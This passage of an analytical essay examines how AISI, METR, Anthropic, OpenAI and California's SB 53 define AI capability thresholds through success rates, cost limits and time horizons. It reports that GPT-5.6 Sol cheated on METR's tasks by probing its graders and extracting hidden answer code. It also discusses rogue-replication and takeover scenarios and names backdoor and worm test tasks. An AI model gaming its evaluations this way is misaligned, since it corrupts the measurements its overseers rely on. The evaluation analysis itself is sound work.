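| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

Ten attempts with each checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one is twice as good as the older one. If the two were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

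AISI treats the newer results as a notable jump in capability, and it has more evidence than these ten attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one never completed it. The newer checkpoint did better on both attacks, so a real improvement seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

### What "first model to finish" means

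AISI calls Mythos Preview the first model to solve "The Last Ones" from start to finish. Its being first depends on how many attempts and tokens AISI gave the models it tested earlier. Opus 4.6 had ten attempts with the full budget of 100 million tokens, but three older models had only five, and the oldest never had more than 10 million tokens. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time and five in a row 59% of the time.

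So being first doesn't establish a large lead. Even if Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, chance would produce a difference as large as 3 of 10 versus 0 of 10 about 21% of the time. The average number of completed steps is better evidence because it also counts progress in failed attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but most of that gap comes from Mythos Preview's three complete runs. Its other seven runs must have averaged about 18 steps, only about 2 more than Opus 4.6's average.

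The lead also lasted only weeks before GPT-5.5 matched the April result. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions sceptics who argue from a range of cyber benchmarks that the two models are about equally capable.

Ten attempts are still enough to show whether a model "can" do the task in some senses of the word. Mythos Preview has succeeded at least once, and it can succeed within a realistic number of attempts. At a 30% success rate, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 97%, and at 11%, the bottom of the interval, it is 69%. Both checkpoints' intervals include 50%, so it is unclear whether either usually succeeds. Neither succeeds dependably, at least with this budget. AISI found that performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more would probably do better.

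AISI itself uses one of the lenient meanings. It concludes from 3 successes in 10 attempts that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has network access. That seems fair, particularly since AISI gives the count in the same post, so anyone who prefers a stricter standard can apply it.

The count is weak evidence of whether a model meets a threshold for hardened targets, such as the one OpenAI applied to Astra, because the simulated network has no active defenders, lacks common defensive tools, and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alerts. AISI therefore says it can't be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. Putting 30% into the earlier formula for detection gives a 46% chance of eventual success if every failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign. That estimate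 is probably too high, because an attack that set off alerts but succeeded in the simulation might have failed against a real security team, so the 30% would itself be lower.

### How METR fits a time horizon

AISI measures the success rate on one long task, while METR combines results from many tasks of different lengths into a time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the model takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with a rate of 50%.

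METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve for the chance of success $p$ on a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t.$$

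Here $\alpha$ reflects how able the model is, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly its odds of success fall each time the tasks double in length. Solving for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $q$:

$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}.$$

At a 50% success rate the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. At 80% the odds are four to one, which makes the horizon shorter by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$. This factor depends only on the slope $\beta$. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, $\beta$ is small and the 80% horizon can be many times shorter than the 50% one.

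A 50% success rate is a good choice statistically because testers learn the most about the position of such a curve from runs that could easily go either way. The information from one run is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. One run near the 50% point therefore gives about as much information as 25 runs near the 99% point.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the method's main authors estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths. This is close to the earlier figure of 299 runs for a 1% bound. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

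### The same models at 50% and 80%

METR's estimates for three models from 2025 show how much the choice of rate matters.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 26 min | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 40 min | 30 min | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |

Opus 4.5 is far ahead of the other two at a 50% success rate, but all three are about equal at 80%. If a threshold covered models that "can complete half a day of skilled work", meaning four hours, Opus 4.5 would pass it at 50% but fall short by a factor of nine at 80%.

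This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.5 was unreliable on short tasks. METR's curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit high and low success rates separately. As the January note explains, a model that does better on long, hard tasks can have a shorter 80% horizon, because its successes on those tasks flatten the whole curve. An 80% horizon therefore depends partly on how often a model succeeds at tasks it usually fails, as well as on how dependable it is.

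METR's data also give reason for caution. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve and found that longer tasks are harder for models, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. All three 80% horizons in the table are near the upper end of this range, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

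Sampling error adds to this. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Stating a 50% rate would clarify what the imaginary four-hour threshold means, but it would not establish whether Opus 4.5 had crossed that threshold. The January note claims no knowledge of whether the true value is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, a 5.3-fold gap takes about ten months to close and a 10.7-fold gap about fourteen. So two developers with the same task-length threshold, one meaning 50% success and the other 80%, might reach it roughly a year apart.

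### Which tasks make up the 50%

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, like other benchmark averages, so the model may not have an even chance at each one. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Retries help only with the last group. If GPT-5 had an even chance of success in each run on those tasks, six runs would raise the share of tasks it solves at least once from 50% to about 66%. The simple pass@k formula predicts 98%. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the standard curve had been right.

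This makes the choice of target important for an attacker. Someone who needs to get into one particular company might find that the model fails however many times they run it, while a criminal who will settle for any of a thousand companies can pick the ones where it nearly always succeeds. Both could be using a model with the same 50% horizon, so a threshold would need to specify whether the attacker can choose the task as well as how often the model must succeed at it.

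### How cheating changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

A stated rate and a fixed set of tasks produce a usable number only if testers can agree on what counts as success. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used to grade its work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

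METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, counting cheating as success raised the horizon only from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. METR found 14 clear cases of cheating in 385 runs in that test.

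Counting cheating as failure is sensible, since a model that reads the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But this standard method could understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids assuming that Sol would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

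How to score cheating also depends on the threat. For automated research, cheating seems clearly a failure, because a developer can't use faked results. This is less clear for cyberattacks, because extracting hidden source code from a system that is supposed to protect it is a small example of what an intruder wants to do. METR's task suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in capabilities led it to believe that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on judging Sol to be an ordinary step forward, and readers can't check all of the evidence for that judgment.

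METR also discloses the limits of its independence. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and that it did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

### The level at which METR would be concerned

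In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR directly compared a time horizon with a level of danger, something the developers' thresholds don't allow. METR was concerned about two scenarios that could lead to an AI takeover. In the first, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. In the second, which METR calls rogue replication, a model acquires the resources to run without people and keeps them when others try to shut it down.

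METR estimated how far OpenAI's models might improve in the following six months if existing trends continued. Its deliberately pessimistic estimate was a 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and most other methods of calculating it gave less than 20 hours. METR argued that even 20 hours would be less than a model needs to cause a catastrophe in either of these ways.

The argument is mostly about reliability. A model with a 50% horizon of 20 hours fails more than half of the tasks that take a person longer than that. METR expected its 80% horizon to be about four times shorter, or five hours, so it would fail more than one in five day-long tasks. Models also tend to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. In METR's example, models that could solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

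To speed up research tenfold, a model would need to work with almost no supervision. Suppose a researcher needs an hour to write some code and six minutes to check a model's version. Then the researcher can work at most ten times as fast, even if the model writes the code instantly and never makes a mistake. METR thinks checking and correcting often takes longer than those six minutes. For rogue replication, the model would have to carry out complex operations while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it, so a single failure could have very serious consequences.

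This statement is more useful than "can fully automate research", because METR gives a task length, a success rate and reasons that a critic can dispute. But METR only names a level it considers too low for catastrophe, not one that would be high enough. A horizon of 25 hours would remove this reassurance without settling whether the model is dangerous, much as a high score on OpenAI's proxy tests leads to more investigation rather than a finding.

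The 20-hour level is also hard to apply, because METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For example, Sol's horizon was below 20 hours by the standard method, but the interval reached 40 and both of the other methods gave estimates far above 20, so METR had to make its decision on other grounds.

A short time horizon is not sufficient by itself either. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research and development was very low. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion, which is different from finding that the risk was high. The reply suggests that METR wants an argument about what a model would do in practice and won't accept a benchmark number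 instead.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

The most common objection to METR's headline number is that nobody would hire a worker who fails half the time. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay written when the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, cites unreliability as one reason AI had not yet automated many jobs that take much less than an hour. METR accepts part of this objection in its January note, saying that some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are hard to spot.

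METR's best reply is that 50% is the point on the curve it can measure most accurately, and that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. It expects horizons at higher success rates to show a similar trend. This is a good answer for tracking progress, and it is supported by AISI's estimates from November 2025, in which the horizon for cyber tasks doubled every 8 months at both 50% and 80%. But the similar growth rates don't help much with a threshold, which concerns the level a particular model has reached. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of nearly five hours is not evidence that the model can reliably do work of that length.

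AISI uses 80% as the main success rate for its own cyber time horizons, and its description of the results is unusually complete. For example, it reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, in AISI's setup and with 2.5 million tokens per task, provided that the tasks resemble those in AISI's test suite. With this description, two people would have most of what they need to agree on whether the claim is true.

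However, models can still outgrow a test that uses a higher rate. Even with the limit on tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, and without the limit success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. The longest task in that suite takes an expert 12 hours. On "The Last Ones", a simulated attack that takes an estimated 20 hours, the same model failed 4 to 7 times out of 10. Its reliability drops sharply somewhere between these two tests, but there are no tasks of intermediate length to show where, and the simulated attack differs from the shorter tasks in more than length.

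As with other success rates, whether 50% is too low depends on how serious the consequences of a failure are. An 80% horizon is more relevant for rogue replication, and even that is probably too lenient for an operation with many stages. For someone privately searching for software flaws, 50% is too strict, and a 20% horizon would be more informative.

METR's formula can be used to estimate how much this matters. The fitted curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, so the 20% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor that the 80% horizon is shorter. For Opus 4.5, the 20% horizon would be about 52 hours. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates beyond nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR warns that its 20% and 80% values aren't independent measurements. But if a threshold is defined as a model that "can" do a week of skilled work, Opus 4.5 might meet it for an attacker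 who can retry in private, while an attacker who needs it to succeed four times out of five could use it only for tasks of less than half an hour.

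## Automated AI research: from a stated pass rate to "fully substitute"

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model with early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously, "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. Anthropic has since rewritten its thresholds for autonomy and AI research several times. The current ones contain no success rate, but they do contain a limit on cost, which implies one.

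### One success in ten, on half of the tasks

The 2023 policy listed five example tasks: setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's API that stole users' access keys, writing a simple worm, inserting a backdoor into an open-source language model, breaking into a vulnerable server, and adding a feature to a web framework. Each was supposed to take a competent expert roughly 2 to 8 hours. The model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks.

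Anthropic also specified most of the other parts of a complete claim, with the main exception of statistical confidence. The model received the task exactly as written, and the person running the test couldn't clarify it. Each attempt had a budget of about \$1,000, roughly the price of eight hours of an expert's time, and Anthropic would use the best elicitation techniques it knew. Each task had its own definition of success. For example, the model with the backdoor had to insult the user in at least 5 of 10 responses to versions of a trigger question, and still answer at least 8 of 10 ordinary questions reasonably.

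Anthropic counted one success in ten as a pass because it expected that a model with a 10% success rate could "likely be easily improved to achieve a much higher success rate". Unlike the argument about attackers who can retry, this reasoning would justify a low rate even for work that has to succeed the first time. Anthropic called the 50% share of tasks conservative. It wanted the test to trigger early enough that effective compute could still grow sixfold before a model became dangerous.

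However, the policy states the threshold in two ways that aren't equivalent. In the main text, it is a "50% aggregate success rate", which most naturally means that half of all attempts succeed, or 25 out of 50. In the appendix, it is only one success on each of three tasks, so 3 out of 50 could be enough. A model with a 6.7% chance of success on every attempt would have an even chance of meeting the appendix's threshold and almost no chance of succeeding 25 times.

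Anthropic applied the appendix's rule to Claude 3 and reports in the model card that the model fell below the threshold because it failed at least three of the five tasks. Claude 3 did pass a simplified version of the fake-interface task, which left out registering a misspelled web address and hosting the service there. Anthropic sometimes used easier versions of the tasks, which is an efficient way to rule out success on the full ones. It also sometimes ran fewer than ten trials when the model kept failing. Five failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 45%, but a failure is stronger evidence of a low rate when the model makes no meaningful progress.

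The same card describes a cyberattack test that combined a success rate with expert judgment. To reach the threshold, the model had to succeed at least once in five tries in two of six classes of difficult challenges, and security researchers had to judge that its work suggested an expert's intuition. Claude 3 scored 30% on one task, but the experts weren't concerned, partly because the model needed substantial hints.

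IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, objects that the boundary of 50% and 10% is "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk". It suggests thresholds such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The objection is correct, since Anthropic never showed that passing three of these five tasks corresponded to any level of danger. But two people reading the same transcripts would nearly always have agreed on whether a model had met the 2023 rule, while they would probably never agree on whether it had added a 0.01-point chance of catastrophe.

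### Why Anthropic dropped the pass rate

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a checkpoint. A model reached it if it could "autonomously" complete "a wide range" of software engineering tasks that take a person 2 to 8 hours. Anthropic kept the task length but changed "at least half" to "a wide range" and dropped "once out of 10 tries".

Reaching the checkpoint also now led only to further testing and faster preparation of safeguards, whereas before it had triggered the safeguards automatically. According to the changelog in the current policy, Anthropic made this change because it had come to believe that the autonomous capabilities it first considered didn't call for its ASL-3 protections.

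At the same time, Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance for any of its thresholds. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, and treat the model as over the threshold if it couldn't. According to the changelog, predefined tests might miss new risks or trigger too early, and the most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one beforehand was impractical.

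Anthropic's review of the policy's first year showed that it had already run into some of these problems. It had replaced the five placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. In one domain, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict it with confidence.

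That last admission most undermines the 2023 numbers, because the buffer was the reason for choosing 50%. The other problems are mostly reasons not to fix the tasks in advance, so Anthropic could have kept "one success in ten, on at least half of the tasks in the current set" and let its staff update the set. The affirmative case was safer in one respect, because doubt now counted against the model. But it left Anthropic to decide how far was "sufficiently far", as it later had to for the biology results of Claude Opus 4.

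### A researcher instead of a set of tasks

Version 2.0 also introduced a threshold for AI research. A model would reach it if it could either fully automate the work of "an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic" or dramatically accelerate effective scaling (growth in effective compute). Anthropic was concerned that AI capabilities might then advance faster than it could evaluate them.

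In version 2.1, from March 2025, Anthropic split these into two thresholds, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, to clarify which of them needed more than its existing ASL-3 standards. Automating an entry-level researcher required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Dramatic acceleration required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model.

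Only the threshold for acceleration had a number, and even that number was much less exact than it looks. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in one year would be about a 1,000-fold increase. The 35 is the product of three estimates: 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for better algorithms and an informal 3 for improvements after training. If the informal estimate were 2, two years of progress would be about a 550-fold increase.

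The requirement that a model "fully automate" an entry-level researcher has no stated success rate, but its wording narrows the possible rates somewhat. Junior researchers often fail, and senior colleagues review their work, so a model could fail fairly often and still do the job as well as a new employee. This version had no cost limit either, so read literally, it would have included a model that cost a hundred times a junior researcher's salary.

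Whether a model can "fully substitute" for a worker depends more on the range of tasks it can do than on its average success rate. Suppose a job has 20 kinds of task. A model that succeeds 90% of the time at 18 of them and never at the other two averages 81%, but someone still has to do those two. A model that succeeds 30% of the time at all 20 may be closer to automating the job, provided that it can retry and somebody reviews the results.

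On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like". It had already raised this difficulty in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When it launched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised not to rely on these assessments alone and to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

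Staff opinion is one source of evidence for such an assessment. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 included a survey of internal use alongside AI-research tests. Employees are well placed to judge a model because they see it fail at real work. But if a survey asks whether the model could replace a junior colleague, each person must choose their own success rate. Two employees who both saw the model complete 60% of the tasks they gave it could reasonably give opposite answers. Asking how many of the last 20 tasks it completed without help would give Anthropic a number to compare across people and models.

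### "Fully substitute", at up to five times the cost

Two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic wrote in a post about the release that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the science of evaluation couldn't show whether they had passed it. Anthropic also rewrote the policy because it thought a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels, and because government action on safety had, in its view, been slow.

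Version 3.1, which followed in April, has no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if either of two conditions holds. The substitution condition is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", at costs "within a factor of 5". The acceleration condition is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The wording of the substitution condition was unchanged in version 3.4, in July.

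A model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher and still fall far below the new threshold, which requires replacing the entire research staff. Anthropic kept the safeguard against misaligned goals but now ties it to a separate threshold, for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. That seems a better trigger, since the opportunity for sabotage depends on a system's access as well as its skill. But Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold just as it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it, and outsiders lost an intermediate point at which the company would have had to announce a result. The policy acknowledges that it "may be sensible to add earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds".

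Anthropic calls any model that crosses the new threshold "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and the public version is heavily redacted, an outside reviewer has to examine the full text. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment to delay lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

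### The success rate implied by a cost limit

"Within a factor of 5" presumably means that the models may cost up to five times as much as the people they replace. Like Google DeepMind's cost condition for automated research, this cap limits how often the models can fail.

Let $c$ be the cost of one attempt, $v$ the cost of checking its result, and $p$ the chance that the result is good enough to accept. If the checks are accurate and the model keeps trying until it succeeds, it needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Each accepted result therefore costs

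$$\frac{c+v}{p}.$$

If the same work costs $H$ when a person does it, and the model may cost up to $F$ times as much, the success rate has to be at least

$$p = \frac{c+v}{F \times H}.$$

Suppose a task costs \$1,000 when a person does it, and each attempt by the model costs \$50 to run and \$200 to check. A factor of 5 allows up to \$5,000 per success, so the model could be a substitute "at competitive costs" with a success rate as low as \$250 / \$5,000, or 5%.

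| Cost of checking one attempt | Lowest success rate within a factor of 5 | Lowest success rate at equal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 5% |
| \$200 | 5% | 25% |
| \$1,000 | 21% | Impossible |

In the middle row, checking is four-fifths of the cost, so making the model cheaper to run would hardly change the required success rate. The last column is close to Google DeepMind's automation level, which calls for "approximately comparable" costs. By this calculation, Google's wording implies a success rate about five times as high as Anthropic's wording does. If checking a result costs as much as producing it, even a 100% success rate would not bring the cost down to that of a human.

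By the same formula, a model that spent the full \$1,000 on each attempt at the 2023 test and succeeded 10% of the time would cost \$10,000 per success, ten times as much as the expert. To stay within a factor of 5, it would have to succeed at least 20% of the time, even if checking were free. For attempts this expensive, the current wording therefore implies a higher success rate than the 10% Anthropic used to state.

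### Who does the checking?

The 5% figure assumes that a person checks each attempt accurately for \$200. If the models replace every research scientist and research engineer, they replace the people who would normally do this checking. Managers could still set priorities, but they could hardly review every experiment. The models would have to do most of the checking, and their checks will sometimes be wrong.

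Suppose that the model accepts a share $s$ of its good results and mistakenly accepts a share $f$ of its bad ones. The share of accepted results that are actually good is

$$\frac{ps}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

With $s$ = 90%, this gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Good results among those accepted, if the model accepts 10% of bad ones | If it accepts 1% of bad ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |
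| 50% | 90% | 99% |

If a model succeeds 5% of the time and a checker catches nine out of ten bad results, about two-thirds of the accepted results are still wrong. For 90% of the accepted results to be correct, the model needs either a 50% success rate or a considerably better checker. Requiring a model to "fully substitute" can therefore raise the required success rate about tenfold, even with the same cost limit.

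Even 90% may be too low, because research results build on one another. If a project depends on ten earlier results and each has a 90% chance of being correct, all ten are correct only 35% of the time. Human researchers also publish mistakes and build on them, so the fair comparison is with the error rate of Anthropic's own staff, which the policy doesn't state.

The required rate also depends on how easy the work is to check. If a model proposes a change that should make training faster, running the training again will mostly show whether it worked, so a low success rate is enough. It is much harder to check whether an experiment answers the question it was designed for, or whether a line of research is worth six more months. An "entire set" of researchers does both kinds of work, so a model that is good only at work that is easy to check doesn't meet the substitution condition.

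### OpenAI's assistant and its research intern

OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement also depend on how much people are still involved. Under its April 2025 framework, a model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

The word "assistant" allows human supervision, so the model doesn't have to succeed reliably. But an assistant is only useful if supervising it takes much less time than doing the work. Suppose a researcher wants five finished pieces of work a week and needs half an hour to check each attempt. At a success rate of 80%, checking takes about 3 hours a week. At 20% it takes 12.5 hours. At 5% it takes 50 hours, which is more than a normal working week, so a 5% success rate could satisfy Anthropic's cost limit and still fall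 far short of OpenAI's lower threshold.

A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. It can be a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. Or it can meet the lagging indicator by causing an improvement as large as the one between two generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. "Superhuman" implies a comparison with the best people, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model has to succeed more often than they do, work faster, or have better ideas.

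In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached a goal outside this framework, an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this finding on its own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting 4 to 8 hours still needed human intervention.

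The overall success rate is missing, but this figure still puts an upper limit on the success rate without help. The system completed fewer than half of these tasks on its own even if every task succeeded, and fewer than 30% if 60% succeeded. Its success rate with nobody available might be higher than the share it completed without intervention, because some interventions may have been unnecessary, for example if a researcher answered a question the system could have resolved itself.

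The claim and the intervention figure are compatible, because interns normally get help and OpenAI's definition includes human direction. But "autonomously" could mean either that a person sets the goal and only reviews the final result, or that the system does most of the work and a person corrects it when it gets stuck. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, which didn't allow even a clarification of the task, every success that needed human input would have counted as a failure. Anthropic's later checkpoint for 2-8 hour tasks used the word "autonomously" but had no such rule, so two testers could have disagreed about more than half of OpenAI's successes.

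### Thresholds for the pace of progress

Anthropic's acceleration condition avoids these problems because it describes an outcome instead of an ability. If AI progress has doubled in speed, it doesn't matter how often the models failed or who checked their work, since the pace already reflects the failures and the checking.

Choosing a baseline for the pace of progress is difficult, and Anthropic has changed its baseline repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress at the 2018-2024 rate into one. Some readers took this to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, so in version 3.1 Anthropic clarified that overall capabilities have to improve twice as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily achieve that, because computing power may also limit progress. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress means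 growth of about 81-fold, as much as in two ordinary years.

Version 3.1 compared the pace of progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions. Version 3.4, from July 2026, added a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended period Anthropic has observed without such contributions, measured over at least three generations of models.

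| Yearly growth expected without AI's help | Fastest earlier growth | Actual growth | Doubled under version 3.1? | Doubled under version 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 9-fold | 81-fold | Yes | Yes |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | Yes | No |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold | Yes | No |

Anthropic made the change because of cases like the one in the middle row, where AI keeps progress at its earlier speed when it would otherwise have slowed. It argues that this trend might continue without accelerating, and it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". This is reasonable for the middle row but less convincing for the last one, where progress is three times as fast as it would be without AI and 1.5 times as fast as ever before, yet the acceleration condition isn't met unless Anthropic expects a further rise. A smaller change also makes the threshold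 harder to meet. Version 3.1 required only that the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration, while version 3.4 requires that this seem "likely".

Under either version, it is difficult to attribute faster progress to AI because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without it, especially at a company whose researchers all use it. Anthropic therefore requires only that automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. This standard of proof seems sensible, but two honest assessors could easily disagree about what is plausible.

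An outcome also takes time to observe. After three months, effective compute would have grown 1.7-fold at the normal ninefold yearly rate and threefold if progress had doubled. Anthropic would have to measure capabilities fairly precisely to tell these apart. If it needed a year to be sure, its models would by then be a year of normal progress ahead of where they would otherwise have been.

The delay matters even more for OpenAI's lagging indicator, which requires five times the 2024 pace. If that pace continues for three months before OpenAI confirms it, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's threshold also requires a much larger change than Anthropic's. If 2024 progress had been a ninefold increase per year, five times that pace would be about a 59,000-fold increase per year, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic's doubling.

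Both companies partly address the delay by including an ability as an alternative criterion. Anthropic also counts a doubling that it "expects" but hasn't yet observed, which makes an earlier finding possible. But to predict a doubling, Anthropic would need to estimate what its models can do and how often they succeed, so the success rate would matter again.

Ability also matters more than outcome if someone steals a model. A company might have a model that could replace its researchers but not use it that way, because it lacks computing power or because of its own safety rules. The company's pace of progress would then look normal, but a thief without those limits could use the model fully. Anthropic recommends that developers at this threshold have security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers. If Anthropic waited for its own pace of progress to double before concluding that this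 security was needed, it would be too late.

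## Statutes and the European code: "materially contribute" and "expert-level assistance"

Developers adopted the thresholds in the previous sections voluntarily, but laws now make some of them binding. California requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The European Union has rules for the most advanced models, and developers can follow a code of practice to meet them. These texts give numbers for computing power and deadlines, and California's law also gives one for the size of a catastrophe. None of them specifies how likely the catastrophe has to be or how often a model has to succeed.

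### California's definition of catastrophic risk

In September 2025, California's governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. Most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above \$500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI laws, contains the four-part definition of "catastrophic risk" that those duties depend on.

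| Part | Wording | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | A "foreseeable and material risk" | None |
| The model's share in the harm | The developer's work on the model, or use of it, will "materially contribute" | None |
| Size of the harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than \$1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Yes |
| What the model does | Gives "expert-level assistance" with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evades control | None |

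All four parts have to be present, so under the act, expert-level help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it might lead to harm on the stated scale. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the act, lists the harm and the model's conduct as alternatives, which would make such help a catastrophic risk by itself.

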